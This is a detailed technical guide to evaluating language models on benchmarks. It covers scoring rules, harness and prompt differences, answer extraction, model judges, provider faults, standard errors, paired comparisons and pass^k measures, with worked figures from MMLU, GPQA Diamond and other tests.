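Both rules have drawbacks. The sum is the log of the probability that the model would write exactly this string next, but it penalizes long names. The per-token average favors names with predictable endings. If the tokens are "Can" and "berra", the second is almost certain after the first, so its log-probability is close to zero and raises the average. The average also depends on how the model splits text into tokens, and another model might treat "Canberra" as a single token.

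lm-eval's normalized accuracy, `acc_norm`, divides each answer's log-likelihood by its length in bytes, which is the same for every model. Canberra still wins under this rule, but narrowly. If the byte count included the space before each name, Sydney would win with a score of −0.286 to Canberra's −0.289.

Biderman and colleagues also describe a nonstandard rule that subtracts an option's log-probability without the question from its log-probability with it. If the model gives "Sydney" −5.0 and "Canberra" −8.0 after a bare "Answer:", then adding the question raises Sydney by 3.0 and Canberra by 5.4, so the rule selects Canberra. This corrects for names that are common in any context.

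If the prompt lists lettered options and the harness scores only the letters, the length of the answers no longer matters, but the model has to connect each letter with its option. Biderman and colleagues tested this on MMLU by keeping the same lettered style of prompt and changing only the strings that the harness scored. Mistral-7B got 58.6% when the harness scored the letters and 48.3% when it scored the answer texts. Falcon-7B got 25.4% with the letters, about what guessing would give, and 29.1% with the texts.

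A tester can apply all these rules afterwards if the log contains every option's log-probability. Two warning signs are that the model picks the shortest option much more often than the shortest option is correct, and that it gives the same letter on nearly every item.

### When to use generation scoring instead

Generation scoring is closer to how people use a model, and it is often the only choice for commercial models because many companies don't release log-probabilities. Likelihood scoring suits base models and small models, which may give the correct option the highest probability but fail to write it in the required form. It also makes the task somewhat easier, since the model can't choose anything outside the listed options.

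Current models can still score very differently under the two methods. On RedSage-Bench, Berriche and colleagues measured Gemma-4 at 45.7% with generation scoring and 86.6% with likelihood scoring. For Qwen3.6 the figures were 85.9% and 59.2%, so a different model leads by a wide margin under each method. These runs did not have the line-break fault. Generation scoring is more relevant for a chat model that will write answers to users, but only if the harness can read the answers. A tester who sees a score like Gemma-4's 45.7% should check the log before drawing a conclusion about the model's knowledge.

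### Three versions of MMLU

The best-known dispute over these choices came in 2023, when users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU on the Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face found that the LLaMA team had adapted the original code from the benchmark's creators in Berkeley, while the leaderboard ran lm-eval. It then tested eight models with both programs and with Stanford's HELM. These are four of them:

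| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon-40B ranked first under lm-eval and third under both HELM and the original code. The prompts differed only slightly. HELM's had an extra space, while lm-eval's added the word "Choices" and left out a line naming the subject. The scoring differed more. The original code compared only the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM required the model's likeliest next token to be the right letter, so the model scored zero on a question if any other token, such as "Zygote", was likeliest. lm-eval summed the log-probabilities over each answer's letter and text.

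The original code and HELM agreed to within 2.5 points on all eight models, so the stricter treatment of words like "Zygote" made little difference, perhaps because every prompt contained five worked examples. Scoring full answer texts more likely caused lm-eval's lower figures for the strong models. A later test by Biderman and colleagues supports this, because Mistral-7B lost ten points when only the scored strings changed. Contributors to lm-eval soon changed its version of MMLU to match the original, and Hugging Face began to rerun the leaderboard.

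Biderman and colleagues found that changing the prompt style on ARC Challenge raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% and Mixtral-8x7B's from 56.7% to 81.3%. Llama-2-7B's score hardly changed (43.5% and 42.8%), while GPT-NeoX-20B's fell from 38.0% to 26.6%. On the easier half of ARC, GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 72.4% to 26.5%, and the developers saw from its completions that it wasn't following the lettered format. They remark that if this format had been standard when the model came out, people might well have concluded that its training data was worthless.

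After the dispute, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized developers for still reporting MMLU scores with non-standard prompting, and published its own runs with every raw prompt and prediction.

### Four versions of GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond has fewer moving parts than most benchmarks. It came with its own code, which hardly anyone uses now. The original step-by-step version called the model twice, as *What the hell Is GPQA, anyway?* explains, once for the reasoning and once for the final choice. Epoch AI compared four implementations from current libraries:

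| Implementation | Instruction to the model | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-eval | Think step by step; no set form for the answer | None | 0.0 for models reached through an API |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Think step by step; last line must be "Answer:" and a letter | Varies by model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | Give the final answer as A, B, C or D | None | 1.0 |
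| Groq's openbench | Last line must be "Answer:" and a letter; no request to think step by step | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

A system message is a standing instruction that comes before the user's text. Even OpenAI's two libraries differ. The version in Inspect's *GPQA* differs from both, since the entire reply must be "ANSWER:" and a letter. A model that reasons privately before replying can still do so, but one that reasons only in its visible text must answer without reasoning first.

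The lm-eval wording lets the model end its response in any format, which makes the answer harder to extract automatically. The simple-evals wording makes extraction easy but penalizes models that ignore the instruction, as happened when Yi-34B-Chat scored below chance. The choice may hardly matter for strong reasoning models on this benchmark, since Epoch AI found no statistically significant differences when it varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss.

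### Extracting the answer

Under generation scoring, a harness usually finds the answer by trying a series of search patterns, from strictest to loosest. *ABCD* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, searches for "answer is", then "Answer:", then the text of the options, and finally takes the last sentence of the reply. If all these steps fail, it picks an option at random. On a ten-option question, a random pick earns the point one time in ten, and a log that stores only the extracted letter would show an answer the model never gave.

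Harnesses that score by pattern matching can fail in two ways. In a parsing failure, the pattern finds no answer. In a matching failure, it finds an answer, but the answer doesn't match the key, perhaps because of extra words or bold type. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately across 36 models and 15 tasks, using patterns adapted from lm-eval. On mathematics problems, pattern matching lowered Llama-3 70B's score by 30.4 points, of which parsing failures accounted for 29.0. On multiple-choice tests, it lowered Qwen-3 32B's score by 23.8 points and its ranking by about 18 places. Matching failures accounted for all but 0.5 of those points.

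Counting empty extractions, the obvious check, would have exposed the problem with Llama but not the one with Qwen. To catch the Qwen problem, the tester has to read a sample of the answers the harness marked wrong, comparing the full reply, the extracted string and the answer key side by side.

The method used to extract answers from replies can reverse the ranking of two strong models. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, scored MMLU replies with pattern matching, a model judge and human graders. Gemma-3-27B scored higher than Qwen-3-32B with pattern matching, but lower with the model judge and the human graders.

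Looser extraction patterns help, but they can also extract an answer the model didn't give. On the benchmark SECURE, Primus-Merged wrote explanations instead of letters. The extractor took the first option letter in each reply, and the model scored 48 points below its peers. In a log, this kind of error appears as a valid letter in the answer field that doesn't match the reply beside it.

The most misleading score in the audit by Berriche and colleagues came from leaving out replies that the scoring program couldn't read. On one task of CTI-Bench, the program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies. Both were correct, so the official method reported 100%. Over all 1,000 items, the score was 0.2%. When the extraction could read the model's replies and the other settings were consistent, it scored 70.9%. A score with this fault has a denominator smaller than the number of items, so the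 results file should always give both numbers.

A strict scoring rule is defensible if the answer format is part of the job. A company whose software reads only the line that begins with "Answer:" has good reason to count a missing line as a failure. But Berriche and colleagues reviewed their eight benchmarks and found that none was designed to test whether a model follows a format.

### A model as the judge

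Instead of writing more patterns, the tester can have another model read the reply. In the simplest case, that model only extracts the answer. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to extract the letter from each multiple-choice reply, and used patterns when the model returned no letter. The second model can also judge the reply, either by comparing it with the answer key or by grading it against a list of requirements.

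Model judges have become more important as benchmarks have moved away from multiple choice. *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes how Artificial Analysis, a leading independent tester, computes its index of model ability. In version 5.0, a model checks whether answers match the key on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions, and models also grade several other tests. The index now lists two multiple-choice tests as legacy evaluations: GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options.

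When there is an answer key to compare against, a good judge model is much more accurate than pattern matching. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that pattern matching gave the right verdict on 88.1% of MMLU replies and 68.0% of GPQA replies, compared with 98.6% and 95.3% for Qwen-3 14B. The size of the judge matters, since Qwen-3 0.6B was right on only 50.2% of the MMLU replies. The reference verdicts came from another model, but human annotators agreed with it 97.5% of the time on a sample. The team also trained a small, 210-million-parameter classifier specifically for this task, and it did about as well as the large judges.

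Judging is harder without a key, when the judge has to say which of two replies is better. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on about 541,000 such judgments. They object to the usual way of validating a judge, which is to report how often it agrees with people, because some agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

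where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. On MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with human verdicts, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Chance doesn't explain all of that drop. If both answers win equally often, *p*ₑ is 0.5, and 84.9% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which the study excludes from the raw agreement but apparently not from kappa.

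The same study found that consistent judges can be badly biased. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always repeated their own verdicts, yet both favoured an answer for its position. Qwen's bias was equivalent to one position winning about 69% of the time instead of 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no such bias. The remedy is to judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and to check the log for pairs whose winner changes. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends judging in both orders, and also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" rather than invent a verdict.

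Sources disagree about whether judges favour long answers. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* calls such bias a persistent problem, while Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between an answer's length and the verdict in any of their 21 judges. Their result is more recent and is based on more data, but they used only one set of grading instructions.

Judges also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then each ranked all eight answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and all eight showed this bias. A tester should therefore avoid using a judge that is also being tested, or at least check its judgements of its own answers against another judge's. Either way, the log has to contain the judge's exact version, its prompt and its full reply.

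### Averaging by item or by subject

Averaging over items gives larger subjects more weight, which makes sense if the mix of questions resembles the intended use. Averaging over subjects is better if the number of questions per subject is accidental, for instance because law exams were easier to collect than astronomy exams.

Averaging over subjects usually increases the chance error, because it gives small subjects more weight. In the earlier example with 100 astronomy items and 1,500 law items, the average over items has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the average over subjects has one of about 1.6.

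A tester can also set the weights by hand. Artificial Analysis gives 132 coding tasks and 3,000 knowledge questions 15% of its index each, because it wants coding and general knowledge to count equally. All three methods use the same per-item scores, so anyone with the log can recompute the result. If a published total doesn't match the published subject scores, the first thing to check is whether the total uses a different kind of average.

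### The service that runs the model

Most testers use large models through an API, a service that takes prompts, runs the model and returns its replies, instead of running the models on their own machines. The developer usually offers one, and if the weights are public, dozens of other companies (providers) may sell access to the same model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, argue that a model's name alone doesn't identify what a customer is using, because providers differ in context length, supported parameters and how they report errors. The weights may differ too. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the Llama services tested deviated from the reference weights.

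Epoch AI tested how the choice of provider affects scores by running several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and keeping everything else constant. It averaged four runs per provider, retried each failed request up to three times, and scored any remaining error as a wrong answer. The provider affected scores for every model, though by varying amounts. Newer models such as GLM-4.6 fared noticeably worse than established ones such as Qwen3, which is a problem because people most want scores for new models.

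Each of the faults that Epoch AI found has its own signature in a log:

| Fault | How it shows in the log |
|---|---|
| Provider limits the rate of requests | Rate-limit errors and no reply, often in clusters |
| Reply comes back empty or cut off | Blank text or a broken sentence, with the token count well below the limit |
| Provider's output limit is lower than advertised | Many replies stop at the same token count, below the requested limit |
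| Request times out | No reply after the maximum waiting time (ten minutes by default) |
| Model falls into a loop | The same passage repeats until the token limit |
| Provider ignores the reasoning setting | Low, medium and high effort give about the same score and length of reply |

Li and colleagues report that some services return the wrong status code or an empty error message, so a failed request can look like an empty response from the model.

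Counting failed requests as wrong answers is reasonable for comparing providers, since a failed request is useless to the customer, but it is a poor way to measure the model. A model that would answer 70% of the questions correctly scores 63% if 10% of requests fail, the same as a weaker model with no failed requests. For its own published benchmark results, Epoch AI doesn't count errors this way and normally clears them up first. A tester who has to report a run with errors can give both the score and the share of failed requests.

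Ignored settings are harder to notice because the replies look normal. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss 120B on Amazon Bedrock through the intermediary OpenRouter, and the model performed the same at all three levels of reasoning effort because the setting never reached it. (OpenRouter paid for the credits used on its platform, and Epoch AI says it kept full editorial control.) Microsoft's Azure had a similar fault. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test by Artificial Analysis of the same model on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, with 32 runs per provider. Six providers had a median score of 93.3%, and Azure had 80.0%. An engineer at Microsoft explained that old serving software had ignored the request for high effort and used medium. After the fix, Azure also scored 93.3%. The lowest score, 36.7%, came from a company that sells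 heavily compressed versions of models, so its weights were different.

A tester can look for hidden differences between a provider and the developer's own API by sending both the same requests. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* does this with 4,000 requests that may require the model to call a tool, such as a search. In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on the official service, all in a valid format. On the provider Together it made 1,893, of which 15% were invalid. On Chutes, another provider, it made 3,657, so it was calling tools for many requests that it answered without them on the official service.

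Both problems show up in ordinary logs, in the field that records why a reply ended and in the count of calls that break the required format. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, which describes an attempt to match Moonshot's results, identifies an outdated chat template on the provider's side as one cause. The model's output is partly random, so a perfect match is too much to expect. When Moonshot AI compared its official service with itself, the decisions to call a tool had an average similarity score of only 76%, so it accepts any score above 73%.

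Even on the developer's own service, the type of API can affect a model's score. Epoch AI cites a 23-point gap reported by MiniMax, a Chinese developer, between its own API implementation and the common format introduced by OpenAI. The gap was on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The common format saves work for anyone who tests many models, but it can leave out features that a particular model needs.

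### Do developers' own scores hold up?

Although much can go wrong in a run, published scores on GPQA Diamond mostly match independent results. Epoch AI compared published scores with its own for eight models, the best it had tested from each company, and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick. The published score for Mistral Large came from a third party that the company endorsed, and it was 2.7 points lower than Epoch AI's.

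This is good evidence against large exaggerations, at least on this benchmark. The test could not have detected small ones, because Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points and only differences of about four to six points or more would have been significant. The comparison also doesn't cover every model. It includes a later and stronger Claude model instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the ten-point gap.

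The agreement is consistent with the provider tests. Developers presumably know the right settings for their own models, and a fault at another company's data centre doesn't affect the score they publish. Independent testers can use the developer's API too, but Epoch AI notes that it often has weaker data-security guarantees, which matters if the test questions are secret.

Testers who use other providers often experiment until they can reproduce a known score. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but it also makes their results more likely to agree with that score. A tester who gets 60% where the developer published 70% will search the logs for a fault, but probably wouldn't have searched after getting 70%.

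## Repeating runs: error bars and success every time

Even a run without faults produces a score with some chance error. An error bar shows how large that error is likely to be, and repeating the run can reduce it. Repeated runs also show how consistently a model solves the same items.

### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of getting a randomly chosen item right, and the item scores 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average is *p*. A right answer lies 1 − *p* above that average and a wrong one lies *p* below it, so the variance (the average squared distance from the average) is

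*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

For independent items the variances add up, so the number of right answers among *n* items has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing that number by *n* to get a proportion divides the variance by *n*². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 77% on the 198 items of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 6 points, so it runs from about 71% to 83%.

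*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the usual starting point for this kind of analysis, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The confidence interval then describes how the model would do on that population. Benchmark authors don't draw their questions at random, so the interval is at best a guide to how the model would do on more questions of the same kind and difficulty. It doesn't account for errors caused by a bad prompt or a broken scorer.

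The formula also relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated benchmarks whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller benchmarks. The formula fails completely when a model gets everything right, such as 20 out of 20, because it then gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never make a mistake.

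For small benchmarks, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for an observed proportion *p* and *z* = 1.96 runs between

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a score of 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. The correction hardly matters on GPQA Diamond, where a score of 77% has a Wilson interval of 70.7% to 82.3%. It matters more for a mathematics competition with 15 problems, or for one subject within a larger benchmark.

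### Item sampling and run-to-run variation

The 3 points on GPQA Diamond combine two kinds of chance, which items are in the benchmark and how the model happens to answer them this time. If *p*ᵢ is the model's chance of solving item *i*, the variance splits exactly into two parts:

*p*(1 − *p*) = variance of *p*ᵢ across items + average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

An average score of 77% doesn't determine how much of the variation comes from the runs and how much from the choice of questions. A model might have a 77% chance of solving each item, in which case all of the variation comes from the runs. Or it might always solve 77% of the items and never solve the others. Then every run gives the same score, but a new set of 198 questions could still move it by several points.

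Repeating the run reduces only the part that comes from the runs. In an example of Miller's, the items range evenly from impossible to certain, so the average score is 50%, the variance across items is 1/12 and the variance between runs is 1/6. On a benchmark of 198 items, averaging several answers per item would then have this effect:

| Answers per item | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 points |
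| 2 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 2.1 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few repeats. After that, only more items help.

One way to get the error bar wrong when repeating runs is to pool all the answers. Sixteen runs on GPQA Diamond yield 3,168 answers. At 77% accuracy, using that number in the standard error formula gives 0.75 points, which is far too small because there are still only 198 different questions. Miller recommends averaging the scores for each question first, then computing the standard error across the 198 averages.

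The other mistake is to report only how much the total score varied between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticizes the paper behind Terminal-Bench, a test of agents at a command line, for error bars of this kind, which don't account for the choice of questions. Wang imagines two models with no randomness that get 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions right. Each would get the same score on every rerun, but the number right has a standard deviation of 5 across different sets of questions, so the gap doesn't show that the second model is better.

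An error bar that covers only variation between runs is appropriate if the questions tested are the only ones of interest. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to 0 often fails to remove run-to-run variation. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, asked six models questions about compass directions, such as which way a person watching the sunset is facing, up to 30 times each. They set the temperature to 0 and fixed the random seed where the service allowed it. This reduced the variation for most models, but across all the combinations of settings they tried, only a small Llama 3 model, run on the team's own Mac with a fixed seed, always gave the same answers.

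The main reason is that a computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model computes each token's score from a huge number of such sums. A server splits these sums among many processors, and the split can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling.

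The resulting differences are tiny and usually change nothing. But if two tokens are almost tied for most likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so in a long chain of reasoning one near-tie can lead to a different answer.

Blackwell and colleagues also sent 100 questions to the same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through Microsoft's service and 90 times through OpenAI's. The averages were 83.3% and 84.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

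Blackwell and colleagues recommend temperature 0 with a fixed seed, because three repeats are then usually enough to estimate the score to within a percentage point. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variation, and his argument is stronger if the aim is to measure a skill. On a true-or-false test where the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, temperature 0 turns every chance above one half into 1 and every chance below it into 0. The runs then agree perfectly, but the variance across items triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the runs can't reduce it.

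Wang found that on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, scores varied more between runs than across items at a temperature of 0.8, and less at 0.2, while the total variation stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature can also change the score. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a larger set of direction questions rose from 55% to 59% when Blackwell and colleagues switched from the default settings to temperature 0 with a fixed seed.

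Under likelihood scoring, a tester can remove run-to-run variation without changing the temperature. The harness scores each item as the probability the model assigned to the right answer letter, rather than as 1 or 0. This doesn't work for a model that has to reason in text before it answers.

### Comparing two models on the same items

If two developers publish scores with standard errors and nothing else, the standard error of the difference is

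SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

This is larger than either model's own standard error. But if both models answered the same questions, a tester with the logs can compare them more precisely by subtracting the scores item by item and computing the standard error of those differences. The same items tend to be hard for both models, so an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels out in the subtraction.

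For right-or-wrong items, only those on which the models disagree affect the result. Let *b* be the number that only model A gets right and *c* the number that only model B gets right. Then

A − B = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

SE(A − B) = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

Suppose A gets 158 of the 198 GPQA Diamond items right and B gets 146, a lead of 6.1 points. The lead could come from logs as different as these:

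| Method | Only A right | Only B right | SE of the difference | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, from the totals | unknown | unknown | 4.2 points | −2.2 to +14.4 |
| Paired, models disagree often | 40 | 28 | 4.1 | −2.1 to +14.2 |
| Paired, models mostly agree | 20 | 8 | 2.6 | +0.9 to +11.2 |

If the models mostly agree, A's lead is statistically significant, though the totals alone don't show this. With only 28 disagreements, the result is worth checking with an exact test. If the two models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss, and 28 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 only 3.6% of the time.

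Wang applied paired comparison to more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that, with one answer per item, the paired standard error of a difference is usually about the same as one model's ordinary standard error. For a model scoring 77% on GPQA Diamond, that standard error is 3 points, so a lead of less than 6 points is weak evidence that one model is better unless the logs are also checked.

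After pairing, most of what remains usually comes from the runs. The difficulty of the items cancels out, but each model's own random slips do not. Repeating the runs therefore helps more in a comparison than it does for a single score. For HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, Wang gives these figures for typical models near 50%:

| Method | SE of the difference | Lead needed for significance |
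|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per item | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per item | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

The gain can be larger when the models are closely related. For two models trained from the same starting point, variation between items contributed only about a sixth as much to the standard error on SWE-bench Verified as variation between runs. Averaging 36 answers per item would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its original size.

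A tester can also work out beforehand whether a benchmark is large enough. Miller's formula for the number of items is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/*K*_A + σ²_B/*K*_B) / δ²

where δ is the smallest lead worth detecting, ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' chances of success, σ² is each model's run-to-run variance, and *K* is the number of answers per item. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a lead of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. With plausible values and no run-to-run variation, detecting a 3-point lead takes 969 items. With 198 items and realistic run-to-run variation, the smallest detectable lead is about 13 points with one answer per item and just under 8 with ten. GPQA Diamond is therefore a poor way to separate two models a couple of points apart, however often someone runs it.

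### Questions that come in groups

All these formulas assume that items are independent. But many benchmarks include several questions about one passage, or one question translated into ten languages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to miss several of the questions about it, so ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten questions about different passages.

Clustered standard errors allow for this by adding a term for every pair of items from the same group:

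SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/*n*²) × sum over pairs of (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on two different items in a group, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If items in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, which has only about three questions per passage, it rose only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.51 points.

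Clustered standard errors need a good number of groups to be accurate. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this with GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics problems into templates and fills each one with different names and numbers. A small mathematics model answered 100 problems at a time. Across repeated draws, the standard deviation of its score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 versions each. The ordinary 95% interval stayed the same width, and with 10 templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, which accounts for the grouping as clustered standard errors do, raised this only to 85%.

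The correction can fail entirely when there are fewer groups. Qiu also drew sets of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. When all 40 came from one project, intervals based on resampling whole projects never contained the true score, because the differences between projects can't be estimated from a single project.

Qiu's solution is to estimate the similarity within groups from earlier results. If ρ is the correlation between items in a group and each group has *V* items, the standard error grows by a factor of about

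√(1 + (*V* − 1)ρ)

For GSM-Symbolic, a pilot on other templates gave ρ = 0.74. With 10 versions per template, this multiplies the ordinary standard error by 2.77, from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. On SWE-bench Verified, published results from a handful of other systems were enough to plan the test of a typical new system.

### pass@k and pass^k

Repeated runs can also measure how reliably a model succeeds, which an average score doesn't show, however precise it is. Two measures do this. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. With *k* = 1, both equal the ordinary score. As *k* grows, pass@k rises or stays the same, and pass^k falls or stays the same.

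To estimate them for one item, a tester runs it *n* times, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and counts the successes *c*. Now imagine picking *k* of the *n* runs at random. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to do this, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, or zero if *b* is larger than *a*. In C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of these selections every run is a failure, and in C(*c*, *k*) of them every run is a success. Therefore

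pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The benchmark's result is the average over its items. If a model solves an item in five of six runs, its pass@4 on that item is 100%, because any four of the runs include a success. Its pass^4 is C(5, 4) / C(6, 4), which is 5/15, or 33%.

Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power overstates consistency on average. If the true chance of success on each run is one half, the true pass^4 is 6.25%. With six runs, this shortcut gives 13% on average, while the formula above averages 6.25%.

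The average also has to come last, because pass^k depends on how the failures are spread over the items. Two models with the same pass@1 of 90% can differ widely:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: solves every item 90% of the time | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| Y: always solves nine items in ten, never the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

X's pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, while Y's stays at 90%. The two have the same expected score and standard error on a single run, so it takes a second run to tell them apart. On 100 items, X's results would differ between the two runs on about 18 items, and Y's on none.

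X is better for writing code that a program can test, because the user can keep trying until the tests pass. Y is better for unattended work, and its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. The same distinction matters for agents, and tau-bench introduced pass^k for them in 2024.

Error bars for these measures need extra care. Qiu's correction worked well for pass@1, but for pass@16, when the problems came from only 10 templates, the 95% intervals contained the true value just 76% of the time.

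### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) applied these measures to questions that most people can answer. The benchmark, from a team at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that change names, order or layout but are meant to test the same skill at the same difficulty. In one prompt, the model must count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. More than half of the families (79) include images.

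To check that the prompts were easy, the team had four people attempt each original prompt without a calculator or the internet, and kept a family only if at least three of them got it right. The team then checked the remaining 251 families for ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys, and removed 115.

Eighteen models then answered every prompt six times, without tools and at their highest tested reasoning effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the answers with the key. The main measure, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly in four runs each, or 16 right answers out of 16. A family's score is the product of its four prompts' pass^4 values. The measure is severe, because a model that gets three prompts right in all six runs and the fourth right in five of six has a family pass^4 of 33%, even though 23 of its 24 answers are right.

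These are the top five models and three others:

| Model | pass@1 | pass^4 | family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
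| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models score between 96% and 98% on a single try but average 85.8% when every run of every variant has to succeed. Small differences also grow, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on pass@1 and 29.4 points on family pass^4. The 95% intervals for family pass^4 extend 4 to 8 points each way, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain.

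Kelly and colleagues compare family pass^4 with family pass@4, the chance of at least one right answer in the 16 tries. Family pass@4 is 100% for each of the top five models and at least 98.5% for all 18. They conclude that leading models "rarely fail elementary tasks from a lack of underlying capability". This is too strong, because a model needs only one success in 16 tries at four different prompts. A model that always solved three of the prompts and never the fourth would get 100% on family pass@4 and zero on family pass^4, even though its runs on each prompt would be perfectly consistent.

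GPT-6.2 Astra comes close to this pattern. Its pass@4 on single prompts is 97.9% and its pass^4 is 97.5%, so repeating a prompt hardly changes the outcome. Its family score is lower because of a few prompts it gets wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts a model failed in all six runs, and half from prompts it sometimes solved.

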